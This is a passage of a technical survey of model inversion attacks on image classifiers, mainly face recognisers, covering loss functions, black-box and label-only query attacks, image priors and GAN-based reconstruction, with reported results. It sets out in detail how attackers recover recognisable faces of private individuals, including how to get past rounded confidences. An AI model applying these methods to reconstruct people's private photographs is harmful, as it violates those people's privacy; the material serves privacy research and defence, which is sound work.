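Smith and colleagues took the attack from *Plug & Play Attacks*, which uses Adam, replaced its loss with a smoothed one and raised its learning rate tenfold. Against an undefended face recogniser, these changes raised attack accuracy from 82% to 97% on one celebrity data set, FaceScrub, and from 46% to 70% on another, CelebA. The team made both changes together, so these figures don't show how much of the gain came from the loss. Another result suggests that the learning rate matters a lot. Against a classifier trained with MixUp, which blends pairs of training pictures, plain cross-entropy at the higher rate did best, raising accuracy on FaceScrub from 49% to 91%. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a vanishing gradient makes cross-entropy unusable.

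Liu, Jiang and Lin (2024), in *Breaking the Black-Box*, also compared losses in a search that uses no gradient. They attacked a CelebA classifier with CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that draws a batch of candidates, ranks them by their loss, and shifts the next batch towards the best ones. Attack accuracy was 78% with the Poincaré loss, 72% with max-margin and 63% with cross-entropy. Vanishing gradients can't explain the 15-point gap between the Poincaré loss and cross-entropy, because CMA-ES uses only the order of the candidates. Cross-entropy and the plain confidence would lead to the same search, since they always rank pictures alike. The Poincaré loss can rank two pictures differently because it also depends on how the remaining output is spread over the other classes. Liu and colleagues don't say why its ranking works better, and they compared the losses on only one classifier.

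### The logit loss and its feature penalty

Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2023) give the fullest study of the score term in *Re-thinking Model Inversion Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks*. They noticed that the leading attacks used different priors and search methods, but all used cross-entropy as the score term.

Just before the logits, a deep classifier reduces the picture to a list of numbers $h$, its features, and each logit is $h \cdot w_k$ plus a constant. Cross-entropy falls when $h \cdot w_c$ rises, and also when the other logits fall. Either is enough for recognition, since the features only have to tell Simon from Peter and David. For inversion, they argue, the features should also lie close to those of Simon's own photographs, which they take the weights $w_c$ to represent. They checked this on three people, using KEDMI, a 2021 attack that trains its image generator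 with the target model's help. A separate network compared the features of the reconstructions with those of the private photographs. The cross-entropy reconstructions were far from the photographs for two of the three people, while those made with a loss based on the logit were close for all three.

The new loss is

$$L = -h \cdot w_c + \beta\, \|h - h_{\text{reg}}\|^2$$

(The paper writes $\lambda$ for $\beta$, but here $\lambda$ is the weight of the prior term.) Without the second part, the easiest way to lower the loss is to make $h$ very long. The attacker has no private photographs, so $h_{\text{reg}}$ has to come from public data. Nguyen and colleagues ran 5,000 public faces through the target model, computed the mean and spread of each feature, and drew $h_{\text{reg}}$ at random from a normal distribution with those values. On one of three target models, this gave an attack accuracy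 3.5 points higher than fixing $h_{\text{reg}}$ at the mean, and on another it made almost no difference.

The penalty helps less than one would expect from the argument for it. In a test with KEDMI, accuracy was 80.5% with cross-entropy, 90.3% with the logit loss and no penalty, and 92.5% with the logit loss and $\beta = 1$, so most of the gain came from dropping the softmax. Leaving the logit unlimited did little harm, probably because the attack searches only faces that a generator can draw and stops after 2,400 steps. At $\beta = 10$ accuracy fell to 85.8%, although the reconstructions' features were then closest to those of the private photographs. Pulling a reconstruction's features towards those of an average stranger can evidently bring them closer to the target person's photographs while making the person harder to recognise.

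### Pictures that suit only one model

Nguyen and colleagues also identified a problem that changing the loss on a single model cannot remove. In what they call "MI overfitting", a reconstruction exploits accidents in the target model's weights, much as a classifier can memorise accidents in its training data. To measure it, they scored 1,500 reconstructions from one target model with a second network trained on the same private photographs. For 26.7% of them, the loss was low under the target model and high under the second network.

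An attacker doesn't have such a second network, but can make substitutes by knowledge distillation, training a new network to imitate the outputs of an existing one. Nguyen and colleagues trained three networks of different designs on public photographs to match the target model's outputs, then averaged the score term over all four models with equal weights. A picture that scores well because of a quirk in one network is unlikely to score well on the other three. The imitations' information about the private people comes only from the target model's outputs, so they add nothing new about the target person and only make it harder for the search to exploit noise.

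The table shows attack accuracy in per cent for classifiers of 1,000 celebrities from CelebA. The public photographs show other people from CelebA in the first three rows and come from FFHQ, a more varied set of portraits, in the last two.

| Attack | Cross-entropy | Logit loss | Distilled models | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 30.6 | 78.5 | 61.2 | 82.4 |
| KEDMI | 80.5 | 92.5 | 84.7 | 92.9 |
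| Wang and colleagues | 60.0 | 68.3 | 64.2 | 74.9 |
| Zhang and colleagues, FFHQ | 17.2 | 56.0 | 50.8 | 72.0 |
| KEDMI, FFHQ | 52.9 | 67.7 | 64.1 | 77.3 |

The older and weaker attack gained most. For KEDMI with matching public photographs, the distilled models added less than half a point to the logit loss's result, well within the variation between runs. They helped much more when the public photographs came from a different source. In one setting, the attack of Zhang and colleagues on a different face recogniser, they helped more than the logit loss did, reaching 74% against 62%. The design of the distilled models also matters. Three networks of another design, DenseNet, raised KEDMI from 80.5% to 89.1% on their own. The logit loss added no computing time, while the distilled models made KEDMI's search take 1.7 times as long.

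Nguyen and colleagues write that their method also improves the Fréchet inception distance, a measure of how far a set of images lies from a set of real photographs. In their results, this holds only for the attack of Zhang and colleagues, where the logit loss lowered the distance from 57 to 49. The distance rose from 28 to 39 for KEDMI and from 17 to 25 for the attack of Wang and colleagues. In those two cases, more reconstructions passed as the target person, but the set as a whole became less like real photographs. One would expect this from a score term that keeps changing the image after the cross-entropy gradient has nearly vanished.

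Testing each finished picture under small changes guards against quirks with less computation. In *Plug & Play Attacks*, the attacker randomly crops, resizes and flips every candidate, averages the target model's confidence over the altered copies, and keeps the pictures with the highest averages. When Liu and colleagues left this selection out of their own attack, accuracy fell from 78% to 73%. AlignMI, a 2025 method described by Zhou and colleagues, similarly averages the gradient over slightly altered copies of the current picture before each step of the search.

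### Estimating the gradient from confidences

An attacker who sees only confidences can still compute most of these losses. Since $\log p_j$ equals $z_j$ minus a number that is the same for every class, the difference between two log-confidences equals the difference between the two logits. These differences are enough to compute the cross-entropy, max-margin and smoothed losses. The attacker cannot compute the raw logit, because the common number is unknown, or the feature penalty, which needs the network's internal values.

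The missing gradient is a bigger obstacle. One step of the pixel-by-pixel estimate that Fredrikson and colleagues used takes 20,608 queries, or 24 minutes at 70 milliseconds each. With exact gradients, their network with one hidden layer had needed about 3,100 steps and the one with two hidden layers about 4,700. At 24 minutes a step, this comes to 52 and 79 days, hence their forecast of 50 to 80 days per face. Softmax regression needed only five or six steps, and there the estimated gradient gave pictures that looked identical to those from the exact one, in about a minute. (At that speed its queries must have been far quicker than 70 milliseconds.)

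Fredrikson and colleagues repeated the attack on the softmax model with the returned confidences rounded. With rounding to the nearest 0.05, the attack no longer produced a recognisable face, and at 0.1 it produced no picture at all. This is probably because a slight change to one pixel moves the confidence by much less than the rounding step, so the two queries used to estimate the derivative return the same number and the estimate is zero.

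They presented rounding as a simple countermeasure but had not tested whether an attacker could adapt to it. An attacker can change many pixels at once, and by larger amounts, so that the confidence crosses a rounding boundary. Returning only the label is in effect the coarsest form of rounding, and label-only attacks now succeed.

Changing everything at once also saves queries. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space*, attacked systems that return a similarity between a submitted picture and an enrolled person. They described each face by 1,024 numbers, the weights of standard patterns called eigenfaces, which they computed from public portraits. At each step the attacker picks a random direction in this space, queries the system a little way forwards and a little way backwards, and moves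 along that direction in proportion to the difference:

$$g = 1024 \cdot \frac{s(a + u) - s(a - u)}{2\sigma}\, u$$

Here $a$ is the current list of weights, $u$ the random direction, $\sigma$ the size of the random changes and $s$ the similarity. A single estimate is very noisy, but over many random directions the steps point along the true gradient on average. The attack used 40,000 queries per face, including ten short trial runs to find a good starting point, which is fewer queries than two steps of the pixel-by-pixel method would take.

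Razzhigaev and colleagues tested their reconstructions by substituting them for one photograph in each matching pair of a standard face-verification test. ArcFace, the system they had attacked, scored 99.8%, the same as with real photographs. FaceNet, which was not used in the attack, scored 92.2%, compared with 99.2% on real photographs. The gap is another case of fitting one model too closely. Similarity under ArcFace kept rising for 45,000 steps, but under FaceNet it levelled off after 20,000 to 25,000 steps and then tended to fall, so the team stopped at 20,000.

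### Searching a generator's inputs with queries

Most later black-box attacks on classifiers search the latent vector of an image generator. A typical latent vector has 512 numbers, compared with 10,304 pixels for even a small greyscale face, and nearly every setting of it gives a picture of a face. The attacks differ mainly in how they pick the next query. Zhou and colleagues describe three that use confidences:

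- MIRROR (2022) runs a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best-scoring latent vectors of each generation and varies them to make the next. It needs no training beforehand, but many queries.
- RLB-MI (2023) uses reinforcement learning. A second network learns which changes to the latent vector the confidences reward, and training that network adds to the cost.
- SMILE (2025) first trains a surrogate, a stand-in for the target model that the attacker can open up, and uses it to find good starting points. A search without gradients on the real target then needs fewer queries.

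Liu and colleagues compared their evolutionary search with two earlier methods on a CelebA classifier, with FFHQ as the public data. Their attack reached 78%, RLB-MI 29%, and a white-box attack 88%. BREP-MI, the label-only attack by Kahla and colleagues, reached 39%, beating RLB-MI even though RLB-MI saw confidences. But Liu and colleagues used StyleGAN2, a powerful public generator, while the two earlier methods used a simpler one. With the simpler kind, their own method dropped to 33%, so the better generator accounts for most of their method's lead.

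The choice of which numbers to search matters even more. StyleGAN2 first turns its 512 inputs into a much longer list of internal settings. The white-box attack adjusts those settings directly, but when Liu and colleagues tried this with their gradient-free search, accuracy fell to 0.03%. Without gradients, the search reached settings that no real input would produce, where pictures could score highly with the target model without the evaluator assigning them to the target class.

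### With only a label

An attacker who sees only the label can't tell whether a small change helped unless it crosses the boundary between two classes. BREP-MI uses these crossings. It starts from a latent vector whose picture already gets the target label, samples points on a sphere around it, and queries the label of each. If every point gets the target label, the attacker enlarges the sphere. Otherwise, the attacker moves the centre away from the points that got other labels. Repeating this takes the search deeper into the target's region, where Kahla and colleagues expect the most typical pictures to be.

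In the same year as its study of the logit loss, the Singapore group introduced LOKT in *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Knowledge Transfer* (Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2023). The method trains surrogates on the target model's labels and then runs a white-box attack on them. Training a surrogate on public photographs labelled by the target model works badly because some of the private people look like hardly anyone in the public collection, so their classes stay almost empty. The attack on a surrogate trained this way was only 6% accurate. LOKT instead trains a generator and has the target model label the generated faces during training. As the generator improves, it learns to produce faces for every class. The same white-box attack on the resulting surrogate reached 42%.

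It is not obvious that this should work, because the surrogate is trained without confidence scores and the attack depends on following one. Nguyen and colleagues explain it by the order in which networks learn. Early in training, a network fits the examples that share a simple, general pattern and becomes confident about them first. Here, those are the faces that clearly show a person's typical features, and the target model also tends to be confident about them. When Nguyen and colleagues compared the two models on generated faces, the target gave low confidence to few of the faces that the surrogate rated highly.

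With three surrogates and a stronger white-box attack, LOKT reached 92% accuracy against the face recogniser IR152, where BREP-MI reached 71%. KEDMI achieved about the same accuracy as LOKT on this type of network with full access, the logit loss and distilled models, although LOKT benefited from a newer search method. With FFHQ as the public data, LOKT reached 62% against another recogniser and BREP-MI reached 43%. People who compared the two attacks' pictures with real photographs preferred LOKT's in 64% of cases.

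LOKT used 12.7 million queries, and BREP-MI about 18 million. At 70 milliseconds each, LOKT's queries would take about ten days if sent one after another. LOKT needs them only to train its surrogates, which cover everyone on the classifier's list, so it can reconstruct another person without further queries. BREP-MI has to start its search again for each person. A service that wants to hinder such attacks would therefore probably gain more from limiting queries per customer than from hiding its confidence scores.

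## Hand-written priors: pixel size, smoothness and feature statistics

An attacker who searches the pixels directly needs a formula that separates likely pictures from unlikely ones. The simplest are short enough to write by hand and need no example photographs. They measure how large the pixel values are, or how much neighbouring pixels differ. A later formula compares the activations inside the network with averages stored in the network.

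### Penalising large pixel values

In 2013, Simonyan and colleagues worked with a convolutional network, which slides small filters across a picture, layer after layer. They had trained it to sort 1.2 million photographs into 1,000 classes of animals and objects. For each class $c$ they looked for

$$\arg\max_x \; S_c(x) - \lambda \|x\|^2$$

where $S_c$ is the logit. The training data were centred on zero, so a picture of all zeros stands for the average photograph, and the penalty measures the distance from it. The search started at zero and followed the gradient to a local maximum. Afterwards they added the average picture back.

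The results contain parts of objects from the class, but don't look like photographs. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, mention dog faces, fox ears and cup handles, and note that such parts recur across a single picture. When they maximised the confidence without the penalty, they reached 99.99% with pictures that were mostly unrecognisable. Adding the penalty made the pictures easier to recognise and lowered the confidence slightly.

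The effect of the penalty is easy to follow step by step. With a step of size $s$, the search replaces $x$ by

$$(1 - 2s\lambda)\,x + s\,\nabla S_c(x)$$

so each step fades the whole picture a little and adds a little of the gradient. The picture stops changing when $x = \nabla S_c(x) / 2\lambda$. For a linear score, the gradient is the list of weights $w_c$ everywhere, and the reconstruction is simply a picture of the weights. For a deep network, the final picture has to be proportional to its own gradient, so any fine pattern in the gradient goes straight into the reconstruction. Such patterns are common. According to *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article on picturing what the parts of a network respond to, the layers that shrink the image between filters leave checkerboards in the gradient, though these may not be the whole cause.

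The squared norm cannot suppress such patterns selectively, because shuffling all the pixels of a photograph leaves $\|x\|^2$ the same.

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, used a version that does one job well, which is to keep the pixels in a normal range. In the form they gave it in 2016, it is

$$R_\alpha(x) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left( \frac{\|x_i\|}{B} \right)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = 6$$

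Here $x_i$ is the colour of pixel $i$, measured from the average, $N$ is the number of pixels, and $B$ is a typical value of $\|x_i\|$. A pixel of half the typical size adds 1/64 to the sum, a typical one adds 1, and one of twice the typical size adds 64. With an exponent of 2, those numbers would be 1/4, 1 and 4. The sixth power therefore penalises ordinary pixels only lightly and extreme ones heavily. As Mahendran and Vedaldi explain, without some such limit the search can raise the activity of many networks just by increasing the contrast.

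### Penalising differences between neighbours

Photographs differ from static mainly in that neighbouring pixels tend to match. Total variation measures how far a picture departs from this:

$$R_{TV}(x) = \sum_{i,j} \left( (x_{i,j+1} - x_{i,j})^2 + (x_{i+1,j} - x_{i,j})^2 \right)^{\beta/2}$$

For each pixel, the formula takes the differences to the neighbours on the right and below, computes the square root of the sum of their squares, and raises the result to the power $\beta$. It then sums over all pixels. The classical version has $\beta = 1$. At $\beta = 2$, the formula is the sum of the squared differences.

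In a single row of pixels, only the differences between left and right remain, and four pixels are enough to compare the penalties:

| Row | Squared $\ell_2$ norm | Total variation, $\beta = 1$ | Total variation, $\beta = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 1 (sharp edge) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0, 1 (static) | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 0, ⅓, ⅔, 1 (ramp) | 1.56 | 1 | ⅓ |

The squared norm is the same for the edge and the static, but total variation is three times as large for the static. The ramp's total variation depends on $\beta$. At $\beta = 1$, it equals the edge's, because three steps of ⅓ add up to one step of 1. At $\beta = 2$, it is a third of the edge's, because three times ⅑ is ⅓.

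Mahendran and Vedaldi found that $\beta = 1$ leaves isolated bright or dark spikes in the reconstruction. Convolutional networks downsample the image as they process it, so the score can depend heavily on some pixels and very little on those between them. The score fixes the values at certain points, and the prior determines how the gaps are filled. Along a row, $\beta = 1$ gives every monotonic change from one value to the next the same penalty. In two dimensions, the penalty grows with the length of the boundary around a bright area, so it is smallest when that area is a single pixel.

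A small calculation confirms this. If the score requires one pixel to be 1 and all the others stay at 0, the penalty is 3.41 at $\beta = 1$ and 4 at $\beta = 2$. Raising the four nearest neighbours to ¼ turns this spike into a small mound, which increases the penalty to 4.70 at $\beta = 1$ but reduces it to 3 at $\beta = 2$.

Setting $\beta = 2$ blurs the image, because the same preference for gradual change softens the outlines of objects. Real photographs have plenty of sharp outlines, and exponents below 1 match their statistics better. At $\beta = ½$, the penalty is 1.73 for the ramp and only 1 for the sharp edge. But such exponents make the spikes worse, so Mahendran and Vedaldi used $\beta = 2$ as their standard setting in 2016. Here the less accurate description of photographs gives the better reconstruction, which is consistent with Gribonval and Nikolova's warning about reading penalties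 as beliefs.

### Blurring and shifting between steps

Some attackers and visualisers write no penalty at all and instead alter the picture after every step. Blurring is the simplest case, and it is nearly the same thing as total variation with $\beta = 2$. In a row of pixels, the gradient of that penalty at pixel $i$ is $2(2x_i - x_{i-1} - x_{i+1})$. Choose the step size so that $s\lambda = 1/8$, and one step on the penalty alone gives

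$$x_i \leftarrow \tfrac14 x_{i-1} + \tfrac12 x_i + \tfrac14 x_{i+1}$$

This is a small blur. The two end pixels have only one neighbour, so they keep ¾ of their own value and take ¼ of the neighbour's. The static row 0, 1, 0, 1 becomes ¼, ½, ½, ¾, and its total variation at $\beta = 1$ falls from 3 to ½. The edge 0, 0, 1, 1 becomes 0, ¼, ¾, 1, whose total variation is still 1. One pass removes most of the static and only softens the edge, but the softening builds up over hundreds of steps. *Feature Visualization* suggests a bilateral filter as a slight improvement, since it smooths flat areas and preserves edges.

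*Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several such operations to get clearer pictures. Mahendran and Vedaldi write that these included applying a Gaussian blur and setting to zero any pixel with a small value or little effect on the network.

Jitter regularises the score instead of the picture. Before each step, the program shifts the picture by a random number of pixels horizontally and vertically, then computes the gradient for the shifted version, so over many steps the search maximises the average score over all the shifts. With a filter whose weights are −1, 1, −1, 1, the static row 0, 1, 0, 1 scores 2, but the same pattern shifted by one pixel, 1, 0, 1, 0, scores −2, so the average is zero. With a filter whose weights are −1, −1, 1, 1, the sharp edge 0, 0, 1, 1 scores 2, and 1 after a shift to the right, so the average is 1.5. Jitter therefore favours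 larger shapes over patterns that depend on exact alignment. Mahendran and Vedaldi, who took the idea from researchers at Google, found that it gave larger and crisper structures.

In *Inceptionism*, Google researchers Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) started from random noise and adjusted it towards what a network classified as a banana. This did not work well until they added a prior requiring neighbouring pixels to be correlated. Their pictures of dumbbells came with a muscular arm attached, presumably because the network had rarely or never seen a dumbbell without one.

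There is some evidence that simple priors help. Mahendran and Vedaldi showed 13 people pairs of reconstructions and asked which was easier to understand. At every network layer they tested, people preferred at least some regularisation to none. However, they were reconstructing particular photographs from the network's internal response to them, which is easier than picturing a class from its label.

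### Matching the statistics that a network stores

Many deep networks contain batch-normalisation layers. During training, these layers rescale each filter's output to a standard mean and variance over a batch of pictures. They also store running averages of the original means and variances for later use. These averages summarise how the training photographs activated the network, and anyone with the weights can read them.

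Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019), in *Dreaming to Distill*, turned them into a prior term. Their method, DeepInversion, generates a batch of pictures at once, starting from random noise, and adds to the pixel penalties

$$R_{\text{feature}}(x) = \sum_l \left\| \mu_l(x) - \hat\mu_l \right\| + \sum_l \left\| \sigma_l^2(x) - \hat\sigma_l^2 \right\|$$

where $\mu_l(x)$ and $\sigma_l^2(x)$ are the means and variances of the filter outputs in layer $l$ over the batch, and $\hat\mu_l$ and $\hat\sigma_l^2$ are the stored values. Static sets off the early filters in ways that photographs do not, so it scores badly. The deeper layers respond to larger shapes, and matching their statistics also constrains textures and parts of objects.

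Yin and colleagues wanted to train new networks without the original data, not to attack privacy, but their tests still show how much difference a stronger prior makes. They inverted ResNet-50, a network trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and gave the resulting pictures to four other ImageNet networks. The table shows the percentage of these pictures that each network assigned to the intended class.

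| Prior used for the pictures | ResNet-50 (inverted) | ResNet-18 | Inception-V3 | MobileNet-V2 | VGG-11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel penalties only | 100 | 28 | 28 | 14 | 7 |
| With feature statistics | 100 | 94 | 93 | 91 | 80 |

With pixel penalties alone, the search produced images that ResNet-50, the network it was run against, always classified as the target class, but few of the other networks did. This is a much more severe form of the "MI overfitting" seen in face attacks on single target models. The other networks still beat the 0.1% accuracy expected from guessing, so even the weaker images contain something of the class, but most of what raised the score was specific to ResNet-50.

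A second test measured how useful the pictures are as training data. The team inverted a network that classified small photographs into ten classes with 95.4% accuracy, then trained a new network on the resulting pictures. The new network reached 13.6% accuracy on real photographs when the team made the pictures from the score alone, 30.0% when it added the pixel penalties, and 91.4% when it also added the feature statistics.

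In a face recogniser, the stored averages would come from the private photographs, so they would describe faces. A penalty on pixels, by contrast, would be the same for faces, bananas and palmprints. But the averages run over everyone in the training data and contain almost nothing about any one person. They also constrain a batch as a whole, so individual pictures can deviate from them. Yin and colleagues tested objects and animals, not people, and noticed that the backgrounds came out simplified and alike, with green for grass and blue for the sea. The method needs white-box access and a network with layers that store these averages. It is also slow, taking about two hours on eight graphics processors to produce a batch of 1,216 pictures.

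### The 2015 face attack

Fredrikson and colleagues called their face attack MI-Face. It searches for a picture that minimises $1 - p_c(x)$ plus an auxiliary term for anything else the attacker has, such as a blurred photograph. An attacker with only a name sets the auxiliary term to zero, so the objective contains no prior at all. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Start from a black picture, with every pixel at 0.
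2. Compute the gradient of the cost and take a step of size 0.1 against it.
3. Pass the result through a clean-up function, which may leave it unchanged.
4. Stop after 5,000 steps, or when the cost is at least as high as it was at each of the last 100 steps, or when it falls below a threshold.
5. Return the picture with the lowest cost.

The paper gives the threshold as a cost of 0.99. The cost is one minus the confidence, so this threshold would end most searches almost at once. The intended threshold was probably a confidence of 0.99.

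They attacked three classifiers trained to recognise the 40 people in the Cambridge collection, whose 400 photographs vary in lighting, expression and whether the person wears glasses. The first was softmax regression, and the second had one hidden layer of 3,000 units. The third had two hidden layers, of 1,000 and 300 units, each trained as an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. The times are averages on an eight-core machine with exact gradients.

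| Classifier | Test error | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | 7.5% | 5.6 | 1.4 seconds |
| One hidden layer | 4.2% | 3,096 | 21.6 minutes |
| Autoencoder network | 3.3% | 4,729 | 11.5 minutes |

For the first two classifiers, the clean-up function returned the picture unchanged. For the autoencoder network, the attack searched the 1,000 numbers of the first hidden layer instead of the pixels, which also made each step faster. At every step, the program decoded those numbers into a picture, removed noise, sharpened the result and encoded it again. This clean-up acts as a prior favouring clean, crisp pictures, but it adds no penalty term, so there is no $\lambda$ to set. Zhou and colleagues describe the whole attack as working under denoising and sharpening priors, but that is true only for the autoencoder network.

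To test whether people could be recognised from the reconstructions, Fredrikson and colleagues paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to match them to photographs. Each worker saw a reconstruction next to five photographs that the classifier had not trained on, and either picked the matching person or said that none matched. The reconstructed person was among the five in 80% of the tasks. In another 10%, the team replaced the reconstruction with an ordinary photograph to check how well the workers matched faces in general. The team ran every batch three times. Workers earned 8 cents per task, plus 5 cents for a correct answer.

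For softmax regression, workers answered correctly 75% of the time overall and identified the person in up to 87% of the cases where the person was present. Accuracy was lower for the two deeper networks, but still at least twice that of guessing among the six options. The one-hidden-layer network's pictures showed only a faint outline of the features, and the autoencoder network's were much blurrier.

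The team also reported nearly 95% accuracy on softmax regression for "skilled" workers, defined as those who completed at least five tasks and got at least three-quarters of them right. This definition selects workers partly by the outcome being measured, so the 75% and 87% figures are a better guide.

The most accurate classifier did not give the best pictures, and softmax regression has a particular reason for doing so well. Training it by gradient descent changes person $c$'s weights by adding multiples of the training photographs themselves:

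$$w_c \leftarrow w_c + s \sum_{(x,\,y)} \big( \mathbb{1}[y = c] - p_c(x) \big)\, x$$

The bracket is positive for photographs of $c$ and negative for everyone else's. Apart from their starting values, the weights are therefore a blend of $c$'s photographs minus a blend of the others'. Five or six steps from a black picture produce little more than this blend, so the attack nearly recovers an averaged portrait from the weights. In a deeper network, the last layer's weights are blends of internal features in the same way, and a blend of features need not form a recognisable image.

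### Why a smooth picture need not be a face

Later researchers considered this kind of attack weak on deep networks. Zhang and colleagues call the 2015 faces blurry and hardly recognisable, and say quality tends to fall as the architecture grows more complex. *Membership Model Inversion Attacks for Deep Networks* (2019) describes the usual result on deep networks as unrecognisable, and *Deep Models Under the GAN* (2017) calls the attack notoriously ineffective on convolutional networks. These judgements are compatible with the matching test, because choosing among five photographs is much easier than recognising a face without candidates.

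The pixel priors fail because they measure how free of noise a picture is. Under both the squared norm and total variation, the most likely picture is uniform and has a penalty of zero. A face has a positive penalty, and a smooth blotch of the same contrast may well have a lower one. These penalties also do not depend on the overall arrangement of the picture. Total variation compares only adjacent pixels, so moving a mouth to the forehead changes the sum only along the seams.

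In the 40-face example, suppose that a prior is so strict that every block of 4 by 4 pixels must have a single grey level. A picture of 92 by 112 pixels then has 644 blocks. Softmax regression still has only 40 logits, so at least 604 independent changes to the blocks leave its output exactly as it was. Without the prior, there are about 17 times as many such changes to the pixels.

In a deep network, the patterns that fill this freedom are closely related to adversarial examples, which are pictures altered slightly to change the predicted class. *Deep Models Under the GAN* recalls a case in which small changes to photographs of a school bus, a temple and a dog made a network classify them all as ostriches. An adversarial attack follows the gradient of a class score with respect to the pixels, as a pixel-based inversion attack does, but it starts from a photograph and stops after a short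 distance. The altered bus has almost the same total variation as the original, so a smoothness penalty would not rule it out as an image of an ostrich.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune studied "fooling images", which a network classifies with high confidence although they have no recognisable content. They made them with an evolutionary algorithm that mutates a picture at random and keeps the new version if it raises the network's confidence for some class. They tested this on a network that reads handwritten digits. For each digit, the algorithm took fewer than 50 generations to produce static that the network classified as that digit with at least 99.99% confidence.

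The ImageNet results in "Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled" bear directly on smoothness priors. Evolving each pixel independently produced static, and median confidence over the 1,000 classes was only 21.6% after 20,000 generations, although 45 classes passed 99%. The paper then evolved small formulas that compute each pixel's colour from its position, which tend to produce symmetrical and repeating patterns. Median confidence reached 88.1% after 5,000 generations, yet people still could not name the class without being told. Many of the images contained one telling detail, such as red stitching on white for a baseball. Removing some copies of a repeated element often lowered the confidence a little, so extra copies raised the score largely regardless of how many belong in one object.

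One proposed explanation is that training a classifier draws boundaries between classes, and the region on one side of a boundary can be far larger than the part that real examples occupy. A picture deep inside the region gets a high confidence score however far it lies from any photograph. A search that increases the score moves deeper into that region, and a pixel prior rules out only the noisy parts of it.

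Using several networks at once does not solve the problem either. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune averaged the confidence over three networks of different designs, and an evolutionary search still found pictures with at least 90% confidence for 231 classes. Averaging over distilled models helped a great deal in the face attacks described above, but those searches were limited to pictures that an image generator could produce.

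Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune suggested in 2014 that a model of the density $p(x)$ would help, because a classifier's high confidence could then count for little when the image itself is improbable. They thought that such models did not yet scale to data like ImageNet. Hand-written priors still have one advantage over density models, which is that it is easier to tell what the network contributed. A penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels contains no information about weightlifters, so if an image generated for the dumbbell class includes an arm, the arm must have come from the network.

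## Learned priors: searching the inputs of an image generator

A penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels can be as low for a smooth blotch as for a face. An attacker who has photographs of other people can instead train a network to generate faces, then search only the images it can produce. Most such attacks use a generative adversarial network (GAN), though diffusion models also work.

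A GAN consists of two networks that learn against each other. The generator $G$ takes a latent vector $z$, a short list of random numbers, usually from a normal distribution, and turns it into a picture $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ takes a picture and returns a score, which should be high for real photographs and low for generated ones. Training alternates between the two. A step for the discriminator widens the gap between its scores for real and generated pictures, and a step for the generator changes its weights so that its pictures score higher. In the version used in the first attack of this kind, both networks work on the same quantity, the average score of real photographs minus the average score of generated ones:

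$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_x[D(x)] - \mathbb{E}_z[D(G(z))]$$

The photographs need no labels. If training goes well, nearly every latent vector gives a plausible face, and a small change to the vector gives a slightly different face.

### The two stages of GMI

In Zhang and colleagues' generative model inversion (GMI), the attacker first trains a GAN on public faces. The GAN's training objective has an added term that rewards the generator when two different latent vectors produce pictures with different features inside the target model. If the target model reacted to all generated faces in the same way, its score could not guide the search.

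In the second stage, the attacker keeps both networks fixed and searches for the latent vector

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \; -\log p_c(G(z)) - \lambda D(G(z))$$

The first part is the cross-entropy score term and the second is the prior term, which is small when the discriminator classifies the picture as a photograph. The reconstruction is $G(z^*)$. Zhang and colleagues ran 1,500 steps from each of five random starting vectors and kept the result with the lowest score term.

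They tested this on CelebA, a set of 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities, with the images cropped to the face and reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. The private data were 30,000 photographs of 1,000 people, and the public data came from the remaining celebrities. The targets were three deep networks, VGG16, ResNet-152 and face.evoLVe, which was then a leading face recogniser. They trained a separate network as an evaluator, and it recognised the private people with 96% accuracy. They compared GMI with a search over pixels that used only the score term, and with a generator that drew faces without using the target model. The table gives attack accuracy in per cent. In the last column, an attack counts as a success if the evaluator ranks the target person among its five best guesses.

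| Target model | Pixel search | Generator alone | GMI | GMI, top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0 | 0 | 28 | 53 |
| ResNet-152 | 0 | 0 | 44 | 72 |
| face.evoLVe | 0 | 0 | 46 | 76 |

The target models assigned all the pixel-search pictures to the right person, although people could see nothing in them. The generator alone produced realistic faces that didn't match any particular person. Since neither worked alone, GMI's success must have come from combining the classifier's information with the generator's. GMI's reconstructions had the right sex in 74% of cases, against 47% for the pixel search and 51% for the generator alone. The more accurate networks leaked more information, which Zhang and colleagues also argue for in a theorem.

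Other teams got lower figures from the same attack. Chen, Kahla and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks*, measured 21% on VGG16 and 31% to 32% on the other two types of network. The gap was wider for a chest X-ray classifier, at 71% in the original tests and 21% in theirs. Attack accuracies from different papers are therefore hard to compare, so the comparisons below stay within one team's experiments wherever possible.

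### A hard constraint and a soft one

The prior enters GMI's objective in two ways. The discriminator term is a penalty that a good enough classifier score can outweigh. The generator restricts the search to pictures of the form $G(z)$, whatever the value of $\lambda$. In the notation of the general objective, the set $\mathcal{X}$ shrinks from all possible pictures to those that the generator can produce. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes the whole family of attacks as restricting the search space to a generator's outputs.

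A generator greatly restricts the pictures a search can reach. A colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers, while a typical generator for this size takes 100, so its pictures form a surface of at most 100 dimensions. In the 40-face example, a search over pixels had at least 10,264 independent directions that left the output unchanged. With a generator of 100 inputs, at least 60 such directions would remain at any typical point. Moving along them changes one plausible face into another instead of adding static, so much of the doubt about which face is the right one remains.

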